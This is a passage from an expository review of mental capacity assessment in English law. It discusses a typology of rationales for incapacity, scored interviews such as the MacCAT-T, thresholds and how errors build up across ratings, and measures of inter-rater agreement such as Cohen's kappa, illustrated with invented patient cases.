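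Stable preference is the hardest sub-ability to assign to a criterion. Only nine passages on it named one, with four naming "communicate" and four "use or weigh". Kim and colleagues choose "communicate" because it requires no guesswork. If a woman asks for sterilisation on Monday and opposes it on Tuesday, the assessor does not know what her decision is. Saying that she cannot weigh the options would be a guess about why she keeps changing her mind. The assessor should look for the reason and, if it is a problem with reasoning, record that separately.

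They admit that this goes against the criterion's legislative history. It also strains the ordinary meaning of the word, since the woman communicates clearly on both days. But the choice has a practical advantage, because an assessor who writes "use or weigh" may feel that the explanation is complete, while one who writes that no settled decision has emerged still has an obvious question to pursue.

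### An invented case, before and after

Mrs Lowe, an invented 81-year-old patient with vascular dementia, is in hospital with a broken hip and wants to go home. Carers could visit during the day, but she would be alone at night. She can explain in her own words that someone who cannot stand without help would be in danger alone at night, and she remembers the conversation the next morning. But she insists that she gets up by herself, although two nurses have to lift her.

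Without the new rules, the psychiatrist writes that Mrs Lowe "does not understand her care needs", and the social worker that she "cannot weigh the risks of going home". The ward manager cannot tell whether the two reports agree. Mrs Lowe's lawyer could attack the psychiatrist's report by asking Mrs Lowe what carers do, because she would answer well.

Under the new rules, both raters record that she understands and retains the information but cannot use it, because she does not accept that she cannot stand unaided and so does not appreciate that the information applies to her. Since she already understands the risks, explaining them again in simpler words would be pointless, but a physiotherapist could help her try to stand and then ask her again about the nights. If she then accepts that she cannot get up and still wants to go home, the original reason for finding incapacity no longer applies.

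The two could still disagree, because the social worker might think that Mrs Lowe knows she can't stand and is too proud to admit it. The rules can't settle that, but they replace a confusing difference in wording with a disagreement about a fact, which both can investigate.

### Objections

The objection that the rationales are not in the Act has become more pressing since 2024, when the Court of Appeal said that assessors need only apply the statutory words "without any gloss". Assessors can still use the typology to explain why someone cannot weigh information, but treating its nine abilities as tests that everyone has to pass would add a gloss.

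The rationales are everyday ideas, not scientific ones, so the boundaries between them are provisional. If researchers found that inflexible thinking and poor imagination came from a single underlying difficulty, there would be less reason to record them separately. The objection that the rationales are unscientific applies equally to the statute, since "use or weigh" is no more scientific than "imagine" or "reason".

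Some lawyers may suspect that the proposal imports the American four-abilities model. It does resemble that model, because it pairs a narrow "understand" with a large category called "appreciate", a word the drafters of the Act deliberately left out. Kim and colleagues answer with evidence from the Act's history. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, approvingly cited the judge's remark in *Re C*, the case of the patient with the gangrenous leg, that a disability can prevent people from believing information they understand. A 1997 government consultation paper likewise separated understanding information from using it, and named delusions and compulsions as things that could prevent its use. This is good evidence that the drafters wanted to cover failures of appreciation, even if they avoided the term. Kim and colleagues also think some overlap between countries is welcome,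 since a large divergence would suggest that capacity is an arbitrary social construct.

The typology differs from the American four-abilities model on emotions and values. Critics have long called that model too cognitive. A man with severe depression may understand that he will die without an operation, accept that this applies to him and compare his options correctly, yet not care whether he lives. Grisso and Appelbaum have argued that their appreciation criterion can handle such cases, but other writers disagree. Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Hermann, Trachsel and others as showing that emotions and values may affect capacity in ways too complex for a single working definition.

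Kim and colleagues set no rule for separating overlapping sub-abilities. A disturbance of emotion or values might show up as a failure to appreciate, a failure to care, rigid reasoning or impulsiveness, and the assessor names whichever is present. All four belong under "use or weigh", so assessors who choose different rationales will at least cite the same criterion. The drawback, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that assessors must learn several uses of one concept.

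Another drawback is that some of the overlap removed from the statutory criteria reappears among the rationales. Two assessors who meet the same woman with anorexia might record that she does not appreciate her danger, that she cannot care about it, or that she cannot think flexibly about it, and all three could be partly true. The proposal has no equivalent of the one-criterion rule for rationales. Perhaps it should not have one, because the woman may have several difficulties, each needing different help.

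### Lists in current guidance

Most lists that assessors now use set out the information relevant to a decision. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Guidance Note* (2026) gathers what the courts have said a person must be able to understand, retain, use and weigh for each type of decision. The *Mental Capacity Assessments Practice Guide* (2026), written mainly for social care staff early in their careers, turns an earlier edition of that note into sample questions. For decisions about care, the relevant information includes what would happen without support, that carers may not treat the person properly, and how to raise a concern.

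These lists address the problem in KK's case, where the experts had asked her to compare the wrong options. They help much less with deciding which ability has failed. One sample question is how the person would feel if they went home without support, fell again and ended up in hospital. A blank answer might mean that the person cannot imagine this, does not believe it or does not care. According to the guide, staff should not paste its questions into assessments or treat them as an exam, and struggling to answer is not necessarily evidence of incapacity.

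Other guidance follows the criteria. NHS England's *How to undertake the 2 stage test* (2025) suggests checking retention by asking the person to recall the information after a short time, with gentle prompts if needed. It also recommends aids such as notebooks, photographs and voice recordings.

The typology has reached clinicians mainly through its developers. In *‘Clear explanation’ in mental capacity assessment*, Owen, Kane and Ruck Keene (2021) offered the rationales as a way for clinicians to show their reasoning, and announced a free website, the Capacity Guide. The *Practice Guide* now recommends that site as preparatory reading. Ann Craft Trust's *Guidance for Social Care Workers on the Assessment of Capacity* also points staff to it, including its material on the functional criteria.

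### Insight and the case of CT

A recent case shows how much can depend on one loosely defined rationale. CT, a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury, had spent long periods sleeping rough. The question was whether he could decide to leave hospital when he had nowhere else to go. Of the nine assessments listed in the judgment, five found that he lacked capacity and three found that he had it. In the ninth, a joint assessment, two doctors found that he lacked capacity and a social work manager disagreed. The split was largely between clinicians and social workers.

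The first judge sided with the clinicians. He held that CT needed to understand and weigh the fact that he had mental impairments that affected his decisions, and found that CT could not. In *CT (Capacity), Re*, Theis (2025) allowed the appeal because the first judge had used circular reasoning, finding that CT could not weigh the effect of his impairment because of that impairment. On that approach, almost anyone with a mental impairment might fail. She sent the case back to the first judge without deciding whether CT had capacity.

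Theis praised the local authority's form, which took assessors through the decision, the relevant information and then each criterion in turn. Some of the clinicians' assessments were less structured. Although she did not want to add to "the growing industry of checklists", she provided one with ten points. Assessors must settle whether the person can decide before asking whether an impairment is the cause of any inability. They must give the person the relevant information rather than expect the person to come up with it. They must also guard against the urge to protect the person and against treating disagreement as a symptom.

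Four of the checklist's ten points concern insight. A person may be able to make a decision despite lacking insight into their general condition, and insight into one's impairment is not part of the legal test. An assessor who relies on a lack of insight must record what they mean by it and how it affects a statutory ability, such as using or weighing information. Kim and colleagues recommend something very similar, although the checklist does not mention their typology.

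The ruling also exposes a weakness in the typology, which puts insight into one's condition and insight into one's care needs in the same subcategory. After CT's case, assessors should distinguish between the two. Mrs Lowe's assessors can rely on her refusal to accept that she cannot stand, because it is directly relevant to spending nights alone. Writing only that she denies having dementia would repeat the first judge's mistake.

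Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* describes the case as a companion to the 2024 Court of Appeal ruling, which held that assessors cannot go straight from disbelief to a finding of incapacity either. The court left the boundary between the criteria open, saying that a patient who does not believe well-established medical facts may be unable to understand them, to use and weigh them, or both. Kim and colleagues would put disbelief under "use or weigh" alone.

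The courts do not insist on a named rationale either. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes the case of BW, a young autistic woman. An expert thought she could decide whether to take psychotropic medication and whether to share information with her sister. The judge disagreed, and found in a single sentence that BW did not understand the relevant information for either decision and could not use or weigh it. If BW stopped the medication, she would probably lose her placement, an important consequence that the expert had not asked her about. If she could not grasp this, the finding about weighing was unnecessary. If she grasped it but did not accept that it would happen to her, the finding about understanding was wrong, at least in the narrow sense of "understanding". The appeal judge upheld the decision. She held that reasons must be clear to parties who know the case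 but need not be long, and that the presumption of capacity does not raise this standard.

### Whether the proposal works in practice

Kim and colleagues say only that their proposal could "in theory" make assessments more transparent, accountable, reliable and valid, and they report no trial with working assessors. Later in 2021, Owen and colleagues also wrote of the typology's potential without citing a trial. The published agreement figure comes from two of the typology's developers sorting passages from judgments, rather than from two unconnected assessors interviewing the same patient.

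Even if the rules worked in a trial, assessors might not use them. Owen and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians can learn the legal rules on capacity but tend not to apply them. They expect clinicians to be more likely to keep using guidance based on hard cases. A trial would therefore need to check assessors' ordinary reports months later, as well as their performance on the day of the training.

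## How answers become scores and scores become a yes or no

An assessor who has worked out which ability is in doubt still has to decide how much of it is enough. Mrs Lowe's two assessors might agree that she partly accepts that she cannot stand unaided, but disagree about whether that is enough. In a scored interview, the assessor makes this decision in two steps, first giving points for each answer and then turning the points into a verdict.

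The best-known scored interview is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which covers Grisso and Appelbaum's four abilities. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) describes an early trial with 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and 40 people from the community without mental illness. As a group, the patients scored lower on understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the community group. Low scores tended to go with symptoms such as disorganised thinking and hallucinations.

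### One interview with the MacCAT-T

The MacCAT-T fixes the structure of an interview but not its content, so someone first has to write a script for the decision at hand. Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, wrote one for 76 Japanese outpatients who were about to start an anti-dementia drug. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes.

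| Part of the interview | What the interviewer explains or asks about | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: disease | The diagnosis, brain shrinkage, memory loss, trouble living independently, slow progress | 0–2 |
| Understanding: treatment | The drug's name, dose, type and effect | 0–2 |
| Understanding: benefits and risks | For most of the drugs: slower memory loss, continued independence, nausea or diarrhoea, insomnia | 0–2 |
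| Understanding: no treatment | No side effects, no trouble taking medicine, slow decline, loss of independence | 0–8 |
| Appreciation | Whether the patient accepts having the disease, and that the drug might help them | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | Whether the patient can name consequences, compare the options, foresee effects on daily life, and choose in line with their own reasons | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | Whether the patient states a clear choice | 0–2 |

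An adequate answer earns 2 points, a partly sufficient one earns 1, and an insufficient one earns 0. When patients struggled, the interviewers repeated the explanation and encouraged them to take in as much as they could.

Suppose a doctor offers the drug to Mr Ito, an invented patient. He repeats nearly everything he has heard about the disease and the drug, and scores 5 out of 6. He remembers that without the drug he would avoid side effects and slowly get worse, and scores 4 out of 8. But when the interviewer asks whether he has any reason to doubt the diagnosis, he says the clinic has mixed up his brain scan with someone else's. He thinks the tablets might do him some good anyway, so he scores 1 out of 4 for appreciation. He compares taking them with not taking them, explains what each would mean for his mornings, and chooses to take them. He gets 7 out of 8 for reasoning and 2 out of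 2 for expressing a choice.

Mr Ito's points add up to 19 out of 28. The average scores of Kato and colleagues' patients add up to about 14, so he would look better than most of them, even though he doesn't believe he has the disease he is being treated for. This is a good reason not to add up the scores, and the MacCAT-T has no total or pass mark. The assessor has to combine the scores with other clinical information to reach a verdict.

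A fixed pass mark would also mean different things with different scripts. Kato and colleagues included only the more frequent and important benefits and risks, and only one alternative, no treatment. A longer list would probably have lowered the same patients' scores. Simplifying the script usually helps people decide, but nobody has established at what point it leaves them with too little information.

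*Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function*, a review of schizophrenia studies, lists the lack of a pass mark as a limitation because it may obscure how capacity relates to memory and other mental functions.

### Other instruments and how far they agree

In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) found 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. Most are based on the four abilities but define them differently. For appreciation, some check whether patients acknowledge their illness and the possible treatments, while others check whether they can foresee the consequences of a decision. Only six instruments cover all four abilities and apply to the decision the patient actually faces. One of these, the Swiss U-Doc, also covers values and emotions, and its form includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own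 biases.

Kupsch and colleagues conclude that most of the instruments have shortcomings as measures. Developers usually report inter-rater reliability but often report little about other kinds of reliability, such as whether a patient would score the same two weeks later. Researchers have often checked validity by comparing the results with expert opinion or with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of general cognition that is unsuitable for judging capacity. Kupsch and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so their conclusion is broad.

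*Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (Mather, Ece and colleagues, 2025) identified 86 measures connected with healthcare decisions in articles from 2018 to 2023, but only 18 directly measured the ability to make them. The rest covered matters such as regret or satisfaction with treatment. The review is part of ARMCADA, a research initiative that aims to build better tests of decision-making for ageing adults. The MacCAT-T was the most common of the 18, appearing in 22 articles. The second most common, which appeared in 12, has questions with correct answers and asks people to compare health insurance plans, a rather different skill from deciding whether to accept a risky operation.

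More than 90% of the articles reported nothing about reliability or validity. Many researchers probably relied on earlier studies of the same instrument, but good agreement within one trained team does not guarantee it within another, especially if the second team has written its own script.

The choice of instrument can affect whether someone is judged to have capacity, because the instruments may not all measure the same abilities. *Agreement Between Instruments for Rating Treatment Decisional Capacity* (Gurrera, Karel and colleagues, 2007) compared the MacCAT-T, the Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument (CCTI) and the Hopemont Capacity Assessment Interview (HCAI) in 79 people with mild to moderate dementia, and found only fair agreement about overall capacity.

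*Assessment of the Capacity to Consent to Treatment (ACCT)* (Moye, 2007), the manual for a later instrument by members of the same team, gives more detail. The table combines the manual's kappas with the number of people who failed on each instrument. The numbers for reasoning and overall capacity follow from the manual's comparisons of each pair of instruments.

| Judgement | Three-way kappa | Failed on CCTI | Failed on HCAI | Failed on MacCAT-T |
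|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.62 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Appreciation | −0.04 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Expressing a choice | 0.16 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Overall capacity | 0.45 | 24 | 11 | 13 |

Nine people failed appreciation on one of the three instruments, but none of them failed it on either of the others. Any two instruments still gave the same result for more than 90% of people, but only because nearly everyone passed.

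The main reason is probably that the instruments define appreciation differently. The CCTI measures it as foresight, while the MacCAT-T and HCAI test for unfounded distrust of the diagnosis or treatment. In a related comparison by the same team, people with dementia had less foresight than healthy people of a similar age but were no more distrustful. A person with dementia could therefore easily fail one version of appreciation and pass the other.

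The instruments also score reasoning differently. On the CCTI, people get credit for each sensible reason, while on the MacCAT-T they have to compare options and work out their consequences. One participant in the team's research gave a single reason and, when the interviewer pressed for more, replied "that is enough". Counting reasons would give this person a low score, which may be unfair because one strong reason can settle a choice.

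More than twice as many people were judged to lack capacity on the CCTI as on the HCAI. So even if two raters agreed on every score, their verdict could be different if they used another instrument.

### Any failure is enough

Someone then has to combine the separate ratings. Under the Mental Capacity Act, failing one criterion is enough to lack capacity, and researchers often use a similar rule. *Effectiveness of a Videoconference-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Program for Patients with Schizophrenia* describes a trial that used the MacCAT-CR, the research version of the interview. Anyone who scored 0 on any item counted as having poor capacity to consent and could be excluded. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study of 92 hospital patients with major depression, in which 22 (24%) were impaired on at least one of three abilities, half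 of them on appreciation.

The rule makes sense if a person needs every ability on the list. But each extra rating is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each rating wrongly fails 5% of capable people, and the errors are independent. With four ratings, 0.95⁴ or 81.5% of capable people pass them all, and the other 18.5% wrongly fail at least one. With nine ratings, 37% wrongly fail at least one. In general, with *n* ratings and an error rate of *e* per rating, the share of capable people who wrongly fail is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

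For the overall error to stay at 5%, each rating could wrongly fail only 1.3% of capable people if there were four ratings, or 0.6% if there were nine. Few assessors could be that accurate. This is a practical reason not to treat the nine rationales as nine tests that everyone must pass, in addition to the legal reason the Court of Appeal has already given.

But errors are seldom independent. A patient who is exhausted, hard of hearing or frightened of the interviewer may do badly on everything. If the same capable people failed every rating, the overall error rate would stay at 5% no matter how many ratings there were.

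Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. For example, suppose one capable patient in ten is having a bad day and has a 41% chance of wrongly failing each rating, while the other nine each have a 1% chance. On average, each rating still wrongly fails 5% of capable patients.

| How errors are related | One rating | Four ratings | Nine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 18.5% | 37% |
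| Partly shared, as in the example | 5% | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| Completely shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared errors produce fewer wrong verdicts overall, but the wrong verdicts fall mostly on the same people. In the example, a capable patient having a bad day has an 88% chance of failing at least one of four ratings. Shared errors also make a wrong verdict look better supported, because an assessor who sees low scores on three abilities may think each confirms the others.

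Anxiety could easily lower a patient's scores across the whole interview. In Kato and colleagues' study, patients with anxiety had lower average scores on every part than patients without it, including 1.9 rather than 2.9 out of 4 for appreciation. If anxiety was preventing them from deciding, the low scores were correct. But if the interview made them anxious, all of their scores may have been too low.

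To avoid wrongly failing capable people, assessors can reassess anyone who fails, on another day. If errors on the two days were independent, and only a repeated failure of the same ability counted, four ratings would wrongly fail about 1% of capable people instead of 18.5%. Reassessment would help much less if the cause of the error, such as deafness, was still present the second time. Requiring two failures would also miss more people who are not competent to decide. If one assessment detects a real failure 90% of the time, two independent assessments will both detect it only 81% of the time.

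### Adding up scores or judging them together

Adding the scores together avoids the build-up of errors because random mistakes in different ratings tend to cancel out, so extra ratings make a total more dependable. Totals are useful for research on groups, such as studies of whether patients with dementia get worse over nine months. But they are a poor way to decide whether one person has capacity, because high scores on some abilities can make up for a very low score on another, as they did for Mr Ito.

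A plain total also gives the abilities different weights, often by accident. In Kato and colleagues' script, understanding accounts for 14 of the 28 points and appreciation for only 4, largely because there is a lot to explain. A researcher could choose the weights deliberately, but would then have to say how much good reasoning makes up for not believing that one is ill, whereas under the Act good reasoning never makes up for it.

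Overlapping sub-abilities cause another problem for totals. If an assessor records a single delusion as a failure both to understand and to appreciate, the patient loses points twice. This wouldn't matter if a single failure were enough to find the patient incompetent.

With the MacCAT-T, the assessor instead makes an overall judgement, considering the ratings alongside the diagnosis, the patient's values and the risks. This is the most flexible approach, and lets the assessor disregard a 0 that came from a misheard question. Moye compares the process to a black box, because researchers can see the verdict but do not yet know which facts clinicians give most weight.

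An overall judgement can also bring back the disagreement that rating sub-abilities separately was supposed to reduce. Two assessors might give Mr Ito the same scores and still disagree about his capacity, though they would know that they agreed about what he could do. Assessors could make the judgement easier to understand by recording which rating decided the case and, if they found capacity despite a failed rating, why they set that rating aside.

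### Where to set the threshold

Whichever rule assessors use, they have to choose a passing score. A common method is to test healthy people and set the threshold well below their average, usually by two standard deviations. If healthy people's scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of them will fail.

Comparing patients with healthy people can keep assessors from demanding too much. Moye notes that healthy adults remember and understand much less of what doctors tell them than one might assume. But a score far below the healthy average shows only that someone is unusual, not that they understand too little to decide. Moye describes a 1995 study that used thresholds based on healthy people's scores. Every patient with mild Alzheimer's disease fell below the threshold for understanding, but only a third did for appreciation. If failing on one ability had been enough to be judged incompetent,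 all of these patients would have lost the right to decide.

Another method is to find the scores that best match expert verdicts. Researchers in Rochester, New York, compared the two methods using the MacCAT-CR. They interviewed 37 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 15 healthy carers about an imaginary drug trial with fairly low risks. Three psychiatrists then listened to recordings of 18 of the patients and judged, by majority vote, that 10 could consent to that trial and 8 could not. For each ability, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated these two groups.

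When they applied the thresholds to all 37 patients, the method made a large difference:

| Basis for the thresholds | Patients who failed at least one ability |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the carers' average | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Psychiatrists' verdicts | 23 of 37 (62%) |

The carers' scores probably produced such strict thresholds because the carers found the interview easy. Ten of the 15 had full marks for understanding, and 13 had full marks for appreciation and for reasoning. A patient could therefore lose only a few points before looking abnormal.

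Even the 62% may be too high. The researchers had used the psychiatrists' verdicts to set the thresholds, but of the 10 patients whom the psychiatrists thought capable, 1 failed the threshold for understanding and 2 failed the one for appreciation. If failing any threshold was enough to be found incapable, all 8 patients whom the psychiatrists thought incapable would have been found incapable, but so would 2 or 3 of the 10 they thought capable, because errors build up across ratings.

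The expert verdicts are also a weak standard, because the three psychiatrists had only sound recordings and were unanimous in only 12 of the 16 cases that all of them judged. The researchers warned against applying their thresholds mechanically to studies with different risks or designs.

Later work supports the general approach. Relias Media's *Tool measures capacity of Alzheimer's patients to give consent for research* reports a study by Jason Karlawish and others in which scores on one subsection of the MacCAT-CR agreed well with expert opinion. This fits the Rochester results, where the score for each ability alone predicted the psychiatrists' verdicts fairly well. If you pick one capable and one incapable patient at random, the capable one will have the higher score about 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the ability.

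A short test of one ability might therefore be enough to identify many people with Alzheimer's disease who need a fuller assessment. This may be because their abilities tend to decline together, or because experts mostly assess understanding when they judge competence. I expect this shortcut to work much less well in psychosis, because a patient may fully understand what the doctor says without believing it.

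The threshold can also depend on the risk of the decision. On this view, a patient needs only modest abilities to choose between two mild painkillers, but much stronger ones to refuse life-prolonging treatment. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, say that major American professional guidelines often endorse this approach and that most theorists seem to favour it, although it remains contested. They also cite a study by Kim and others, which found that the risks and benefits of a patient's decision clearly influenced clinicians experienced in assessing capacity.

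Under a risk-based threshold, someone may have enough ability to accept a life-saving operation but not enough to refuse it. Moye cites a 1996 study suggesting that assessors more often find incapacity in people who refuse treatment than in people who accept it. A risk-based threshold could justify some of that difference, but the same pattern would appear if assessors wrongly treated disagreement as a symptom.

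### Whether abilities come in degrees

A threshold would be less arbitrary if people either had an ability or lacked it, with few cases in between. Marcus, Poythress and colleagues (2010), in *Adjudicative Competence*, looked for such a divide among 721 people charged with serious crimes in eight US states. Of these, 278 were in hospital because a court had found them incompetent to stand trial, 246 were jail inmates receiving mental health care, and 197 were other inmates.

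All of them had taken a version of the MacCAT for criminal defendants. Its appreciation scale has six questions about the person's own case, such as whether their lawyer will help them and whether they will be treated fairly. Interviewers score the reasons behind each answer, giving 2 points if they are plausible, 0 if they are clearly implausible or missing, and 1 if the interviewer remains unsure. A man who shot a police officer might know that he is on trial for murder but score badly on appreciation because he expects leniency for being a special agent of God.

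The researchers used two statistical methods to test whether the scores came from two distinct groups of people. One measures how strongly answers to different questions are related among people with similar scores. If there are two groups, the relationship should be weak at scores where nearly everyone belongs to the same group and strongest where the groups are evenly mixed. If the ability is graded instead, there is usually no clear peak.

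They then compared the results with simulated graded and two-group data, using an index from 0 (clearly graded) to 1 (clearly two groups). Appreciation scored 0.74 with one method and 0.71 with the other. The result held when they left out the inmates who were not receiving mental health care. Factual understanding scored 0.49 and 0.34, which suggests that it is graded or at least has no clear divide.

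This is fairly good evidence for a real divide in appreciation among these defendants, but the divide does not match the legal verdicts. Only 31% of the people hospitalized as incompetent fell into the low-appreciation group. Even among those whom hospital staff also judged incompetent, only 43% did. Some of the others may have been incompetent for a different reason, such as being unable to work with a lawyer. A complicated case may also require more ability than a simple one. Marcus and colleagues therefore warn against treating the statistical divide as the legal threshold.

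The scoring may also have contributed to the result. Interviewers had to judge whether a person's reasons were plausible or distorted by disordered thinking, which encourages an either-or answer more than questions about facts do. The study also excluded people with diagnoses that suggested an organic condition, so it provides little evidence about dementia. Foresight, the kind of appreciation that dementia seems to impair most, could well be a matter of degree.

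### Whether to give up the single verdict

Fogal and Schwan think there is a more basic problem than where to put the threshold. They describe two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who are both 40 and have a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Each has an infected toe and refuses to have it amputated, partly because paranoia makes them doubt their doctors and partly because they dislike the idea. Their abilities are identical and their choices are equally complex. But Hansel has other serious illnesses, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's doctors could treat hers.

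Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal. A risk-based threshold gives this result because only Gretel would be judged to have capacity. But a finding of incapacity is supposed to mean that a person cannot make an autonomous decision, one that reflects their own beliefs and values. The danger to Hansel's life doesn't make his decision less autonomous than Gretel's. The real reason to overrule him is to protect him, and the finding of incapacity hides this.

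Using the same threshold whatever the risk would give both patients the same verdict. A low threshold would let Hansel refuse and probably die, while a high one would overrule Gretel for little benefit. Readers who think that both refusals deserve respect, or that neither does, will not see this as a problem. Fogal and Schwan answer that these readers can construct their own pair of cases, since anyone who accepts risk-based thresholds must believe that such a pair exists.

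Another reply is that doctors have to respect only decisions that are autonomous enough, and that Hansel's is not. This would work if "enough" meant the same for everyone, but if the required level of autonomy rises with the danger, the outcome still depends on concern for the patient's welfare. A more modest reform, proposed by Navin and others, would recognise three kinds of capacity so that more patients could refuse treatment. Fogal and Schwan are sympathetic, but object that patients would still be judged either to have or to lack each kind, depending on the risk.

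One proposal would replace the capacity verdict with a new measure of patient autonomy and a new approach to deciding who has the final say. Someone must still have the final say, so a yes-or-no decision would remain, but it would no longer be mistaken for a simple report of what the patient can do.

Assessors who rate sub-abilities could adopt part of this idea and still give a verdict. They could rate each ability without considering the risk, then state separately how much ability they think the decision requires. Hansel and Gretel would get identical ratings, and the reports would show that only the required level differed. If two doctors disagreed about Hansel, they could then see whether they disagreed about his thinking or about how much danger he should be free to accept.

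This openness could make it harder to protect someone like Hansel in England. If his assessor found that he met the Act's criteria, he could refuse the operation, however unwise that was. The assessor could not overrule him merely because the stakes were high.

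## How agreement between raters is measured

Two doctors who write separate ratings for Hansel can see where they disagree about him. To find out how often doctors disagree in general, researchers ask them to judge the same patients and count the matching verdicts. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of patients who get the same verdict from both raters.

Percentage agreement can be high even if the raters rate patients at random. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, 2016) describes two people who each sort items at random, putting 10% into one category and 90% into another. On average, both choose the small category for 1% of the items and the large one for 81%, so they agree on 82%, as would two assessors who each judged a random 10% of their patients incapable.

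### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most by which any two raters could beat chance. Kappa is the share of that possible improvement that they achieve.

Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, provide real figures. Two interviewers separately judged 55 patients and gave the same verdict on 50 of them. One found that 24 patients lacked capacity, and the other found that 25 did. The calculation has four steps:

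1. Observed agreement is 50/55, or 0.909.
2. By chance, both would find incapacity in 24/55 × 25/55 of the patients, or 0.198, and capacity in 31/55 × 30/55, or 0.307.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 0.198 + 0.307, or about 0.51.
4. Kappa is (0.909 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.82.

"Chance" here means the agreement the interviewers would have reached if each had found incapacity just as often but had picked the patients at random. This gives a baseline to compare with their actual agreement.

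### When few patients lack capacity

Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common incapacity is among the patients. Suppose two assessors see the same 200 people at a clinic where incapacity is rare. Each finds 10 people (5%) incapable, and they agree on 182, which is again 91%. Chance agreement is now 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, and kappa falls to about 0.05.

| | Hospital patients | Invented clinic |
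|---|---|---|
| Both raters find incapacity | 22 | 1 |
| Only the first rater does | 2 | 9 |
| Only the second rater does | 3 | 9 |
| Both find capacity | 28 | 181 |
| Percentage agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Chance agreement | 0.51 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Both pairs of raters disagreed on 9% of their patients. If they had given verdicts at random, the hospital pair would have disagreed on 49% and the clinic pair on only 9.5%. So the hospital pair did far better than chance, but the clinic pair did only slightly better.

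*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with two vets who judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 88% of left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly all of them. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The vets also passed most of the right eyes, but they disagreed about only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91. So kappa can be high when a finding is rare, but only if the raters rarely disagree.

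In the clinic example, the low kappa describes the results better than the high agreement does, because the two assessors found 19 people incapable between them and agreed on only one. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. The kappa of −0.04 for appreciation in the comparison of three capacity instruments arose in much the same way.

The prevalence effect is more misleading when readers compare kappas from different settings. Suppose that every assessor misjudges 5% of capable people and 5% of incapable people, and that their errors are independent. Two such assessors will have a kappa of 0.81 in a setting where half the patients lack capacity, but 0.45 in one where only 5% do. A reader who saw only the kappas might conclude that the second setting had worse assessors.

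### What to report with kappa

The four counts in the table are the most useful addition, because readers can calculate almost everything else from them. Kowalska and colleagues recommend several other figures, including a confidence interval, which shows how precise the estimate is.

Researchers can measure agreement on each verdict separately. For incapacity, they double the number of patients whom both raters found incapable, then divide by the total of both raters' findings of incapacity. The result is 0.90 for the hospital patients and 0.10 for the clinic patients. The same calculation for capacity gives 0.92 at the hospital and 0.95 at the clinic. The clinic's raters therefore agree about who is capable but not about who is incapable.

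Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It shows what kappa would be if both verdicts were equally common and the raters gave them equally often. In both examples it is 0.82. Gwet's AC1, another alternative that Kowalska and colleagues mention, estimates chance agreement differently and would be 0.90 for the clinic. Either figure is worth reporting beside kappa, but on its own it would hide that the assessors could not agree on whom to protect.

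Researchers should also report how often each rater found incapacity, because the balance and symmetry of the raters' totals affect kappa, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes. Suppose two assessors agree on 60 of 100 patients, and one finds 60 incapable while the other finds 70. Their kappa is 0.13. If the second assessor finds only 30 incapable and they still agree on 60 patients, kappa doubles to 0.26, even though they differ much more in how often they find incapacity.

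The highest kappa two raters can reach depends on how often each finds incapacity. For the hospital interviewers this maximum is 0.96, so the small difference in how many patients each found to lack capacity hardly limited their kappa. The 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from about 0.66 to 0.97 by the usual approximate formula. It is wide because there were only 55 patients.

### Ordered scores, several raters and overlapping categories

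Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally. But on a MacCAT-T question scored 0, 1 or 2, raters who give 1 and 2 disagree less than raters who give 0 and 2. Weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement, and uses the same weights to calculate the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each score 100 answers, giving 0 to 20 of them, 1 to 30 and 2 to 50. They give the same score to 80 answers and differ by one point on the rest. The result depends on how much credit a one-point difference earns:

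| Credit for a one-point difference | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary kappa) | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Half (linear weights) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Three-quarters (quadratic weights) | 0.95 | 0.695 | 0.84 |

The raters are no more consistent in the bottom row than in the top one, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researchers state the weights.

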